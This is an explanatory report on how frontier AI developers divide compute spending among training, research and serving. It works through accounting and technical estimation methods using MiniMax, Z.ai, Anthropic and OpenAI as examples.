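# How frontier AI developers divide compute spending among training, inference and research

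## What counts as training, inference and research compute

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known in 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (xAI until SpaceX bought it). Their models run on huge numbers of specialised chips, and the work those chips do is usually called "compute". Compute was Anthropic's largest expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public (reported in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

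A developer has a limited number of chips at any time and divides them among training new models, running experiments to learn how to train better ones (research), and running finished models for users (inference). Inference for customers is also called "serving". Outsiders seldom see how a company divides its chips, and the available figures often use the same term for different things.

### From trial run to daily use

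Before committing a large cluster to a new language model, researchers test ideas, such as a different mix of data or a change in design, on small versions of it. These versions have fewer parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers then retest the ideas that work on larger versions. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates trends in AI from public evidence, notes that people often call these tests "derisking runs". Experiment compute includes these runs and basic research that never leads to a product.

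Next, during pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens (pieces of text, each about three-quarters of an English word) and adjusts its parameters to predict the next token. This is usually the largest single job. Epoch AI estimated that pretraining GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, took 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and lasted 90 to 165 days.

A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training fixes that, partly with examples of good answers and partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The pretraining and post-training that directly produced a released model make up its final training run. Some models go through most of this training but are never released. Meta trained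 Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000 H100s and did not release it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

Serving a model starts on release day and lasts as long as people use it. By release day, the researchers have gone back to small trial runs for its successor, so a developer's chips are nearly always being used for research, training and serving at once, for different models.

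Research and development (R&D) compute covers everything used to develop models: experiments, synthetic data, final training runs and unreleased models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that final runs made up less than half of this spending at three companies. The term "training compute" can therefore mislead. When Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, it meant the final run alone. It thought the total for developing GPT-5 was probably higher, because OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute had grown from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

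### Two rules of thumb

Two approximations turn a model's size into an amount of arithmetic:

- training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
- inference operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* therefore puts this "forward pass" at about two operations per parameter. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to change every parameter and takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. This brings the total for training to about six operations per parameter for each token.

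*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* also gets six operations per parameter per token, by adding up the matrix multiplications in a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. A layer has 3DF parameters in its feed-forward part and 4DNH in its attention part, where the letters stand for the dimensions of the matrices. Training the layer takes 18DF + 24DNH operations per token, six times its parameter count. The sum leaves out the step in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones. That step takes little compute for short texts but a lot for long ones, so the rules undercount the total for those. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for these models only the active parameters count.

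Pretraining a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Each token the model later reads or writes takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations. Serving the model will therefore have used more operations than pretraining once it has processed more than 30 trillion tokens for users, three times the number it trained on.

### Why "training versus inference" is too coarse

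The usual division of compute into training and inference is confusing. Inference means running a model without changing it, but people generally use the word to mean serving customers, which leaves out a lot of inference.

Reinforcement learning is the clearest case of training that includes inference. The model has to write attempts before it can learn from them, and writing is inference, which takes 2 operations per parameter per token. Learning from an attempt takes the usual 6, so if training uses every attempt once, writing accounts for a quarter of the operations. But a model writes one token after another, and the chip must fetch parameters from memory at each step, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining uses 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed, a share known as utilisation, and that reinforcement learning uses 5 to 20% (their appendix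 also gives a lower range, 1 to 10%). If utilisation is 5% for writing and 25% for learning, writing takes about 63% of the chip time. Any attempts the developer discards raise that share.

To produce synthetic data, one model writes worked solutions or rewrites documents, and another model trains on the result. The chips do only inference until the second model starts to learn. Staff also run models for their own work. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, noted from the prospectus that Anthropic's internal use of its Claude models in April 2026, valued at list prices, exceeded that month's personnel expense before stock compensation. Anthropic does not pay itself list prices, so this figure is a measure of volume and a poor guide to cost.

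Inference that doesn't serve customers could become a large share of compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a 2025 supplement to a scenario about fast AI progress, projects that the leading company will spend 20% of its compute in 2027 on generating synthetic data and another 5 to 10% on running AI systems that do research. A classification by type of calculation would count this 25 to 30% as inference, together with the compute that runs chatbots for customers.

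Serving is also hard to classify, because much of it earns no fee. Free users of a chatbot take up chips just as subscribers do. Advertising has begun to pay for some of them. *Explaining inference cost* (Rijo, 2026) compares a price of $25 per thousand ads shown, or 2.5 cents each, with a cost of under a cent per answer. The cost of free use can be hard to find in company accounts. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reported that the company booked $10.59 billion of this under research and development, $6.05 billion under cost of revenue (the direct cost of what it sold), $527 million under sales and marketing, and $42 million under general administration. These figures don't show which line includes the cost of free users.

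It is also not always clear which company a chip's compute should be counted under. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models through their clouds. Anthropic pays for the chips used in such sales of Claude and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI booked 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's sales and did not pay for the chips. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding this compute could change its figures for the two developers by 10 to 25%.

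Dividing compute by purpose, into R&D and serving, avoids most of these problems. Finer divisions depend on how each company classifies its spending, which outsiders cannot check. For instance, leaked figures for OpenAI's 2024 spending listed "training" and "research" separately, but Epoch AI combined them because nobody outside OpenAI knew how the company distinguished them.

### Four ways to measure a split

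Besides defining the categories, a compute breakdown has to specify what it measures. "Half of our compute goes to research" could refer to dollars spent over a year, chip-hours (one chip in use or on reserve for one hour), operations performed, or installed capacity, which is the chips available on a given date. Analysts often give capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed on paper. Epoch AI uses the speed for 8-bit arithmetic, 1,979 trillion operations per second. An H100 runs half as fast in the more precise 16-bit arithmetic common in training.

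Dividing a job's operations by the product of the chip's peak speed and its utilisation gives chip time, and multiplying chip time by an hourly price gives dollars. Utilisation and price both vary. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reported 150 to 180 trillion operations per second per A100 chip with its GPT-NeoX training code. That is roughly half of the chip's peak and well above the range that Denain and Wu assume for newer chips. At their ranges for utilisation and price ($1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour), the 6 × 10²⁴ operations of the pretraining example would cost between $7 million and $34 million.

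A hypothetical example shows how this affects the split. A company rents 60,000 H100s for R&D all year, on a long contract at $2 per GPU-hour. In January it launches a product, and demand is higher than it expected. It adds H100s for serving at a steady rate, from none on 1 January to 80,000 on 31 December, on short contracts at $3 per GPU-hour. Utilisation is 25% for R&D and 10% for serving.

| Measure | R&D | Serving | R&D share |
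|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent in the year | $1.05 billion | $1.05 billion | 50% |
| Chip-hours | 526 million | 350 million | 60% |
| Operations performed | 4.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 79% |
| Installed capacity, 31 December | 60,000 | 80,000 | 43% |

All four percentages are correct, so the company could truthfully say it is devoted mainly to research or mainly to its customers. But the gap in operations depends heavily on what kind of R&D the company does. Denain and Wu point out that experiments waste chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs, so a company that mostly runs experiments would get fewer operations from its R&D chips than the table shows.

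Real prices can differ by more than those in the example. Epoch AI thinks Google's own chips cost it less than $1 per H100-equivalent hour. Google has also agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026. If these are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, they amount to about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and Google will pay around $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour.

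Comparisons between companies also depend on the unit used. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's total. But an OpenAI memo to investors estimated that by the end of that year Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, measured in electrical power. Epoch AI gives two possible explanations, that Anthropic added most of its chips late in the year or that it paid less for them, and does not favor either. Google's finance chief has said that the cloud business accounts for about half of the company's machine-learning compute, but it is unclear whether that means half the power, the money or the chips.

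### Renting and owning chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use, mainly from hyperscalers (companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that run very large data centres). People in the industry call this "buying" cloud capacity, though the buyer owns nothing. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI mostly get their compute from a parent company that owns it.

Compute spending is recorded differently depending on whether a company rents or owns its chips. A renter normally records the cost of a year's chips as an expense of that year. An owner records the upfront cost of the chips and the building as capital spending, then spreads it over their years of use as depreciation. SpaceXAI's first large data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, took about $6 billion of capital spending in 2024 and began operating that September. Spread over six years, that is $1 billion of depreciation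 a year, but Epoch AI estimates that only about $300 million of it fell in 2024. Renting the first 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each from September to December would have cost nearly $600 million. A comparison of 2024 spending could therefore count the same data centre as $6 billion, $600 million or $300 million, and the $300 million figure excludes electricity and staff. Comparing Meta's capital spending with OpenAI's cloud bill mixes these measures on a larger scale, and the distortion is greatest when a company is growing fast.

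People also confuse long-term contract commitments with spending. Forlini reported that Anthropic has committed to pay between $542 billion and $567 billion for future compute and infrastructure, about a hundred times its compute expense for the second quarter of 2026. Some of those contracts run for 20 years. The company is also moving towards an arrangement between renting and owning, called Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic leases the compute for five years at a total rent of $125.2 billion.

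Even when a developer rents its compute, the expense it reports for a year can be less than the value of the compute it used that year. Leaked figures for OpenAI's 2024 spending showed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion, which raises the share of the year's compute spending that went to R&D (training and research) from 69% to 74%.

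## How to work out a company's split from accounts and technical data

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. They are far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic, but to list they had to publish detailed accounts, which state the cost of compute for development separately. Most developers don't publish such accounts, so outsiders have to combine whatever accounting figures they can find with technical estimates. This procedure has four steps, and the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai are a good way to test them.

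### Step 1: Find the compute in each accounting line

An income statement groups expenses by what they were for. Cost of revenue, which some companies call cost of sales, normally includes the compute that serves paying customers. Research and development includes training runs and experiments. Sales and marketing may include compute for free users and trials. For each line, the analyst has to work out how much is compute and what it was used for.

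MiniMax's listing document reports spending on inference and training compute separately. In the first nine months of 2025, the company's cost of sales was $41.0 million, of which $38.0 million went to cloud services for inference. Most of the rest was commission to outside distribution channels. Its R&D expense was $180.3 million, of which $142.4 million went to cloud services for training. Most of the rest went to staff. Selling expenses were $39.3 million, almost all for promotion, and the document lists no separate compute item under them.

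MiniMax uses "training" broadly here to include experiments with model designs, early prototypes and large-scale evaluations. The evaluations are inference done for development. MiniMax also moves capacity between training and inference as its needs change, so the split in its accounts depends partly on how it records the use of shared chips.

### Step 2: Estimate inference cost from the gross margin

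Press reports about private companies often give just revenue and gross margin, the share of revenue left after cost of revenue. In that case:

- inference cost ≈ revenue × (1 − gross margin)

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 inference cost at $2.7 billion by subtracting a reported 40% margin from revenue of $4.5 billion.

The formula gives the whole cost of revenue, including any part that isn't compute. The difference is small for MiniMax, whose revenue of $53.4 million and gross margin of 23.3% give a cost of revenue of $41.0 million, about 8% more than the company spent on inference.

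The formula overstates Z.ai's inference cost by a factor of 2.7. In the first half of 2025, the company had revenue of 190.9 million yuan and a gross margin of 50%, so the formula puts its inference cost at 95.5 million yuan. Z.ai spent only 35.8 million of that on computing fees and 37.6 million on payroll. It earned 85% of its revenue at the time by installing models on customers' own systems, which takes a lot of staff time and little of Z.ai's compute.

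The formula suits a business that runs models for its customers and charges for access. If a company reports margins for each of its businesses, it is better to apply the formula only to the one that sells this access. Z.ai's cloud business had revenue of 29.1 million yuan and a margin of −0.4%, so the formula gives 29.2 million yuan, which is much closer to the actual computing fees.

### Step 3: Build up training cost from operations

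A company that publishes no accounts may still publish the size of its models and the amount of data it trained them on. The 6 × parameters × tokens rule turns these into operations, and two more formulas turn operations into money:

- chip-hours = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)
- cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is in operations per second, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

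Suppose a model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train on Nvidia H800 chips, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 25% utilisation, each chip performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour. The run takes about 3.4 million chip-hours and costs about $6.7 million at $2 per chip-hour.

The peak speed has to match the arithmetic used in training. Denain and Wu used the 16-bit speed for every model in their sample except MiniMax-M2, which MiniMax trained in 8-bit arithmetic. For that model they used 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which would cut the cost in the example to $4.4 million. Utilisation can matter even more. If the same number of operations went into reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation, the cost would be $34 million.

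To allow for this uncertainty, Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations with different values for utilisation and price. Within each simulation, they applied the same price and utilisation to every model because they thought both depended mostly on the market and the period. This stops errors from cancelling out across models, as they would if each model had its own random values.

Often the number of operations is itself a guess. MiniMax did not disclose enough about its video model, Hailuo 02, for a precise estimate, so Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Their median estimate of $18 million is about 40% of their total for the models MiniMax released in 2025.

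Adding up spending on the final training runs of released models gives only a minimum for R&D compute spending, because those runs can be a small part of it.

The spending period should also start earlier than the release period, because a developer pays for training before it releases the model. Denain and Wu assume a gap of one quarter, so they compare the models MiniMax released in 2025 with its spending from October 2024 to September 2025. The accounts don't give a total for that period, but subtracting the $103.1 million for the first nine months of 2024 from the 2024 total of $140.6 million, then adding the $142.4 million for the same months of 2025, gives about $180 million. The $141 million that Denain and Wu quote for MiniMax covers calendar 2024, so it shouldn't be compared with the models released in 2025.

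### Step 4: Check the total against installed capacity

A chip rented all year is paid for 8,760 hours, whether or not it is busy. This links annual spending to the number of chips:

- annual spending = chips × price per chip-hour × 8,760

If there is independent evidence of a company's capacity, such as the electrical power its data centres draw, analysts can compare it with the capacity estimated from the accounts. A large gap suggests that the assumed price of compute is wrong, that the figures cover different dates, or that some compute is missing from the accounts.

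Epoch AI used the formula in reverse to estimate Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2024. It estimated that the company was then spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year and paying $1.95 per hour, which gives 209,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic's spending over the whole year was lower, at $2.5 billion. Dividing that by the same price gives 146,000, which is closer to the year's average capacity than to the year-end figure. When a company is growing fast, its annual spending therefore gives too low an estimate of its capacity in December.

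Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from both its spending and its disclosed power use. For the end of 2025, it got 1.64 million H100-equivalents from spending and 1.74 million from power, a difference of about 6%. For the end of 2024, it got 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI prefers the power-based estimates because OpenAI disclosed its power use for those dates, while the spending method requires an assumption about how quickly spending grew within each year.

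At $2 per H100-hour, the $180.4 million MiniMax spent on training and inference in the first nine months of 2025 would rent an average of about 13,800 H100-equivalents over that period. The 3.4-million-hour run in step 3 would occupy all of them for about ten days.

### MiniMax and Z.ai as a worked case

Epoch AI has published a spending breakdown for the two companies and Anthropic. The last two rows of this table are calculated from its figures.

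| Spending, $ million | MiniMax, Jan–Sep 2025 | Z.ai, Jan–Jun 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 142 | 183 | 4,100 |
| Inference compute | 38 | 9 | 2,700 |
| Staff | 48 | 72 | not separated |
| Other | 86 | 48 | 2,900, including staff |
| Total | 314 | 312 | 9,700 |
| Compute as share of total | 57% | 62% | 70% |
| R&D as share of compute | 79% | 95% | 60% |

Compute was therefore 57 to 70% of total spending across the three companies. The 57% figure, for MiniMax, is probably too low, because Epoch AI seems to have added the company's "other income" to its expenses. MiniMax's four expense lines add up to $282.7 million, while Epoch AI's total is $314 million. The difference is almost exactly the $31.2 million that MiniMax reported as other income, mainly interest and investment gains. Without it, compute was 64% of MiniMax's spending.

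Z.ai's total also looks high. Its expense lines add up to about 2.08 billion yuan ($289 million at the exchange rate Denain and Wu use), and the difference has no obvious explanation. With the lower total, compute was 66% of spending, and the range for the three companies narrows to 64–70%.

Both companies spent far more on compute for development than for serving customers, but MiniMax's split has been shifting toward inference. R&D took 92% of its compute spending in 2023, 84% in 2024 and 79% in the first nine months of 2025. R&D compute spending still rose by 38% between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, while inference spending roughly doubled.

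Z.ai's 95% needs more caution. Customers who run its models on their own machines pay for the chips, so Z.ai's accounts exclude that inference. The disclosed R&D figure also omits some development compute. Denain and Wu point out that it includes only fees to outside suppliers, although Z.ai also owns and leases some hardware. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, which Z.ai published under its earlier company name, reports capital spending of 462.3 million yuan in 2024 and 74.7 million in 2025. Not all of this would have been for chips, but a company can keep using hardware for years after it cuts its purchases.

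A year later, Z.ai's business had shifted to cloud services. According to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), they brought in 825 million yuan, or 86.5% of revenue, at a gross margin of 24.6%. Step 2 gives a cost of about 622 million yuan for providing them. R&D expense was 2,131 million yuan. If both amounts had been spent entirely on compute, serving would have made up 23% of compute spending. The true share could be higher, since R&D expense includes salaries, or lower, since the cost of cloud services includes some things besides compute.

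Another figure in the same announcement allows a rough check. Z.ai reported that its cloud revenue per yuan of compute, counting both training and inference, increased about 14 times in a year. Cloud revenue itself grew 28-fold, so compute spending must have roughly doubled. Doubling Epoch AI's total for the first half of 2025 gives about 2.8 billion yuan, and 622 million is 22% of that. Serving probably grew from about 5% of Z.ai's compute spending to roughly a quarter in one year.

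### Common errors

A company can book the cost of free use under marketing or R&D, which makes serving look cheaper than it is. A high gross margin at a company with many non-paying users is a warning sign. MiniMax's consumer apps averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, but only about 1.8 million people paid during that period. Its gross margin was 4.7% on these apps and 69.4% on its platform for developers and businesses. The low consumer margin suggests that MiniMax includes free use in its cost of sales. A consumer margin near 70% would have been a reason to look for the missing inference costs in another line of the accounts. An analyst can also compare the company's total payments to cloud providers with the compute in its cost of revenue and R&D.

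Some companies treat research compute as an investment and amortise it, charging part of the cost to each of several years. Suppose a company spends $1 billion, then $2 billion, then $4 billion, and spreads each year's cost over two years. Its third-year expense is half of the $2 billion plus half of the $4 billion, or $3 billion, which is a quarter less than it spent that year. An amortisation note reveals this practice, as do cash payments for compute well above the reported expense. The actual spending is harder to work out. Epoch AI doubled the expense for OpenAI's 2024 research compute, but that works only if none of the expense comes from an earlier year. In this example, doubling the expense would give $6 billion instead of $4 billion.

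A developer's compute split can leave out inference run by partners, depending on how the developer books their sales. Suppose a cloud company sells $100 of access to a developer's model, and the chips cost $40. A developer that books the whole sale, as Anthropic does, reports $100 of revenue and $40 of compute. One that books only a 20% share, as OpenAI did before 2026, reports $20 of revenue and no compute for the same amount of inference. The accounting note on revenue usually explains whether a company books partner sales in full. If no accounts are public but a partner advertises the model on its own cloud, there is reason to ask whether the split includes that inference.

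R&D expense includes staff pay, so counting all of it as compute makes the estimate too high. For MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025, the estimate would be 27% too high. Assuming a fixed share for compute is unreliable too, because the share changes as a company grows. MiniMax's cloud services rose from 39% of R&D expense in 2022 to 79% in 2025. Staff pay can also account for some of the growth in R&D expense. Z.ai's R&D expense rose by 44.9% in 2025, and CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) attributed the increase to a larger team and share-based pay as well as computing fees. Where the accounts don't list pay separately, an analyst can estimate it roughly by multiplying the number of R&D staff by a plausible salary. MiniMax had about 300 people in R&D and spent $28.5 million on their pay in nine months, or about $127,000 a year each.

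Some figures quoted as results are projections. The Anthropic figures in the table come from a press report on the company's own "optimistic" projections in December 2025. Epoch AI expected them to be close to the final results because the year was nearly over. Earlier forecasts can be much further off. OpenAI booked payments to Microsoft under R&D for 2025 that were about $1.6 billion higher than its projection for all R&D compute that year. If the source of a figure dates from before the end of the period it covers, the figure is at least partly a forecast, even if later articles present it as actual spending.

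## OpenAI's compute spending

OpenAI is a private company, so outsiders know about its compute only from leaked documents, court testimony and a few numbers the company chose to release. By a rough estimate from these sources, serving users took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and probably a little over 40% in 2025. The share for 2026 looks about the same as in 2025, but the evidence is thinner.

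### 2024: a leak and a guess

The 2024 split comes from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024 and that journalists also saw. They list $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and an amortised $1 billion for research. Epoch AI doubled the research figure to estimate the amount spent within the year. That brings R&D compute (training plus research) to $5 billion and the total to $6.8 billion, of which inference is 26%.

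The doubling assumes that OpenAI was spreading research spending over two years, but this guess has little effect on the split. If it was three years, research would come to $3 billion and serving would fall to 23% of the total.

The inference figure is less certain. The documents date from September, so their numbers for the last quarter were projections. Epoch AI found the $1.8 billion plausible because, with revenue of about $3.7 billion, it implied a margin of around 50%. The audited accounts that Zitron later obtained show the same revenue but a cost of revenue of $2.65 billion, which leaves a margin of only 28%. Some of the extra $850 million is probably payment fees, customer support and other costs that aren't compute. If all of it was spent on inference, then inference made up 35% of compute spending.

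The same accounts list R&D expense of $7.81 billion. Subtracting Epoch AI's estimate of $5 billion for compute leaves $2.8 billion for staff and everything else. The estimate is therefore consistent with the accounts, though a somewhat higher or lower one would be too.

### 2025: the audited accounts and the cloud bill

The accounts are more useful for 2025 because they show how much of each line OpenAI owed to Microsoft, its main cloud provider. The last column of this table is the difference between the first two.

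| 2025, $ billion | Total expense | Owed to Microsoft | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 19.18 | 10.59 | 8.59 |
| Cost of revenue | 7.50 | 6.05 | 1.45 |
| Sales and marketing | 5.73 | 0.53 | 5.20 |
| General and administrative | 1.57 | 0.04 | 1.53 |
| Total | 33.98 | 17.21 | 16.77 |

*OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (The Energy Mag, 2026) gives the same figures, citing the Financial Times, which confirmed them with people familiar with the matter.

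These numbers don't match the one analysts had been using. Epoch AI uses a reported cloud compute bill of $16.3 billion for 2025, but Microsoft alone charged OpenAI $0.9 billion more than that.

The most likely explanation is that the $16.3 billion was at least partly a forecast. OpenAI had projected about $9 billion for R&D compute and, in the summer of 2025, $6.6 billion for inference, a total of $15.6 billion, which is close to the reported bill. Actual spending then exceeded both projections. *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* (Muppidi, 2026) reported that inference costs quadrupled to $8.4 billion. Microsoft alone charged $10.6 billion for R&D compute.

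Two other things could explain part of the gap. Microsoft's charges may include items besides compute, such as other services or a share of sales. A report based on cash payments would also give a different total from audited accounts, which record expenses. OpenAI paid for some of its computing with credits from Microsoft, which The Energy Mag lists among the non-cash items, and it still owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year.

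Adding the $10.6 billion that Microsoft charged for R&D to the $8.4 billion of inference gives $19.0 billion of compute, of which inference is 44%. This is the best single estimate available, but it omits R&D compute from other clouds, which surely accounted for some of the $8.59 billion of R&D expense outside Microsoft. The rest of that expense went mostly to staff, including their share awards.

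If compute made up 79% of OpenAI's R&D expense, as it did at MiniMax, R&D compute would be about $15.2 billion. If inference spending equaled the $7.5 billion cost of revenue, it would then be 33% of compute spending. At the other extreme, inference would be $8.4 billion of a $16.3 billion total, or 52%. Inference therefore took between about a third and a half of compute spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes the 2025 split as roughly even, which is near the top of this range.

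### Where the free users are

TechSpot reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week and that about 50 million of them pay. The published figures narrow down where OpenAI books the cost of serving nonpaying users, but they aren't enough to be certain.

OpenAI tracks an internal figure called compute margin, which Fortune (2025) describes as the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* that this margin rose from about 52% at the end of 2024 to about 70% in October 2025. On 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion, those margins imply that serving paying users cost between $3.9 billion and $6.3 billion. The rest of the $8.4 billion cost of serving all users, or $2.1 billion to $4.5 billion, would be the cost of serving free users.

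If OpenAI booked all of that under sales and marketing, other clouds would have had to supply at least $1.6 billion of it, because Microsoft's charges on that line were $527 million. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's dominance as a supplier. Cost of revenue could include at least part of the spending, since it was $7.5 billion, which is $1.2 billion to $3.6 billion more than the cost of serving paying users.

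So most of the cost of free use is probably counted in cost of revenue. If the $8.4 billion figure is right, some must be counted elsewhere, because that figure exceeds total cost of revenue by $0.9 billion. The remainder is probably in sales and marketing, and Microsoft's $527 million in that category could be a large part of it.

This is less certain because sources disagree about whether OpenAI's gross margin rose or fell. Muppidi reported that it fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, while the audited accounts imply that it rose from 28% to 43%. The Decoder calls the 33% figure an "adjusted" margin, so the two are evidently different measures. If OpenAI had moved the cost of some free use out of cost of revenue during 2025, that would help explain the opposite trends and would fit the fivefold jump in sales and marketing expense. A change in a cost unrelated to compute would also help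 explain them.

The split changes little either way. Counting only cost of revenue as serving, and comparing it with Microsoft's R&D charges, lowers serving's share from 44% to 41%.

### What the power figures add

OpenAI has also disclosed that its computing used 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. No other frontier developer has published such a series.

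Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's computing capacity from its power capacity. It assumes that OpenAI keeps the chips it rents for several years, so the power added each year went to the mix of Nvidia chips on sale around then. Power roughly tripled each year, but estimated computing capacity roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more work per watt. It rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million two years later, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million for the later figure. Part of the uncertainty is whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover only computing equipment, which Epoch AI considers 90% likely. If they also include cooling and other overheads, the number of chips is lower.

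The capacity figures provide a check on the 2025 bill. If capacity grew at a steady rate through the year, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents. A bill of $16.3 billion then works out at $2.07 per H100-hour, and $19.0 billion at $2.41. Both prices are plausible, so this check can't establish which total is right, though it would have exposed a total that was wrong by a factor of two. It also can't show how the spending was split, since a chip draws much the same power whether it is training a model or answering a user's question.

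### 2026: $50 billion, mostly undivided

In early May 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in the company's court case with Elon Musk that compute had cost OpenAI about $30 million in 2017 and would cost about $50 billion in 2026, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026). The 2026 figure is about three times the reported bill for 2025, or 2.6 times the $19.0 billion estimate. Most of the $50 billion was still planned spending when he testified.

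Later reports allow a rough test because they give quarterly revenue and operating loss, which add up to total costs, including stock compensation.

| 2026, $ billion | Revenue | Operating loss | Total costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 5.7 | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| Second quarter | 6.7 | 12.3 | 19.0 |
| Third quarter | 10.0 | 13.5 | 23.5 |

The first row comes from *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), the second from *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (CBINEWS, 2026), and the third from *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026).

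Costs for the nine months were $57.5 billion. If fourth-quarter costs only match the third quarter's, the year's total will be $81 billion, and Brockman's $50 billion for compute will be 62% of it. Compute was between 48% and 56% of OpenAI's costs in 2025, depending on which total is right, so his figure requires either higher fourth-quarter costs or a larger share for compute. Neither would be surprising. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that spending accelerated sharply in the second half, and that OpenAI now expects to burn about 80% more cash in 2026 than it had forecast. Not all of the increase is compute. OpenAI is also paying to develop its own chip, Jalapeno, and a consumer device, according to 金融界's *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026).

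None of these reports divides the year's compute spending between R&D and serving. The closest is 龙's breakdown of the first quarter, which shows $3.5 billion for cost of revenue, mainly inference, and $8.6 billion for R&D. In 2025, Microsoft's charges made up 55% of R&D expense. If compute made up 55% to 79% of R&D expense in the first quarter, serving took 34% to 43% of compute spending.

Serving's share of compute spending for the whole year can be estimated from the gross margin, as for Anthropic in the previous section. OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion. At the first quarter's margin of 39%, cost of revenue would be $21 billion, or 43% of Brockman's $50 billion. If the margin fell back to 33%, serving would account for 47%. If it reached 52%, the bottom of the range that The Decoder says OpenAI is aiming for in future years, serving would account for 34%. These percentages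 divide an estimate from one source by a forecast from another, and they leave out any free use booked as marketing.

Free use is still growing in absolute terms. 金融界 reports 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying ones, so about 1.1 billion don't pay. It adds that OpenAI's cash burn may force the company to reconsider which parts of the business to prioritize. Serving free users less generously would be one of the quicker ways to make chips available.

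### Inference on other companies' chips

OpenAI's cloud bill excludes the inference that partners run on its models, and its computing capacity in gigawatts probably does too. Microsoft sells access to the models through its Azure cloud and builds them into products such as its Copilot assistants. Amazon now offers them through Bedrock, its service for renting AI models.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that Microsoft's part might add around 25% to OpenAI's compute, with 50% as an upper bound. By September, Epoch AI was treating 25% as a high estimate. Neither figure covers Amazon.

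Counting partner-run inference can considerably raise the share of compute that goes to serving. If OpenAI's 2025 compute is 100 units, with 44 for serving, adding 25 units of partner-run inference raises serving's share from 44% to 55% (69 of 125 units). Adding 50 units raises it to 63% (94 of 150).

The true addition may be smaller. Zitron reports that Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million in 2025. OpenAI's share of Microsoft's sales was 20% at the time, so if the whole payment was that share, the sales were about $1.5 billion. Serving them at the same cost per dollar of revenue as OpenAI's own products would take about $0.9 billion of compute, or 5% of OpenAI's total. But Zitron doesn't say what the payment was for, and it may not cover Microsoft's use of the models in its own products.

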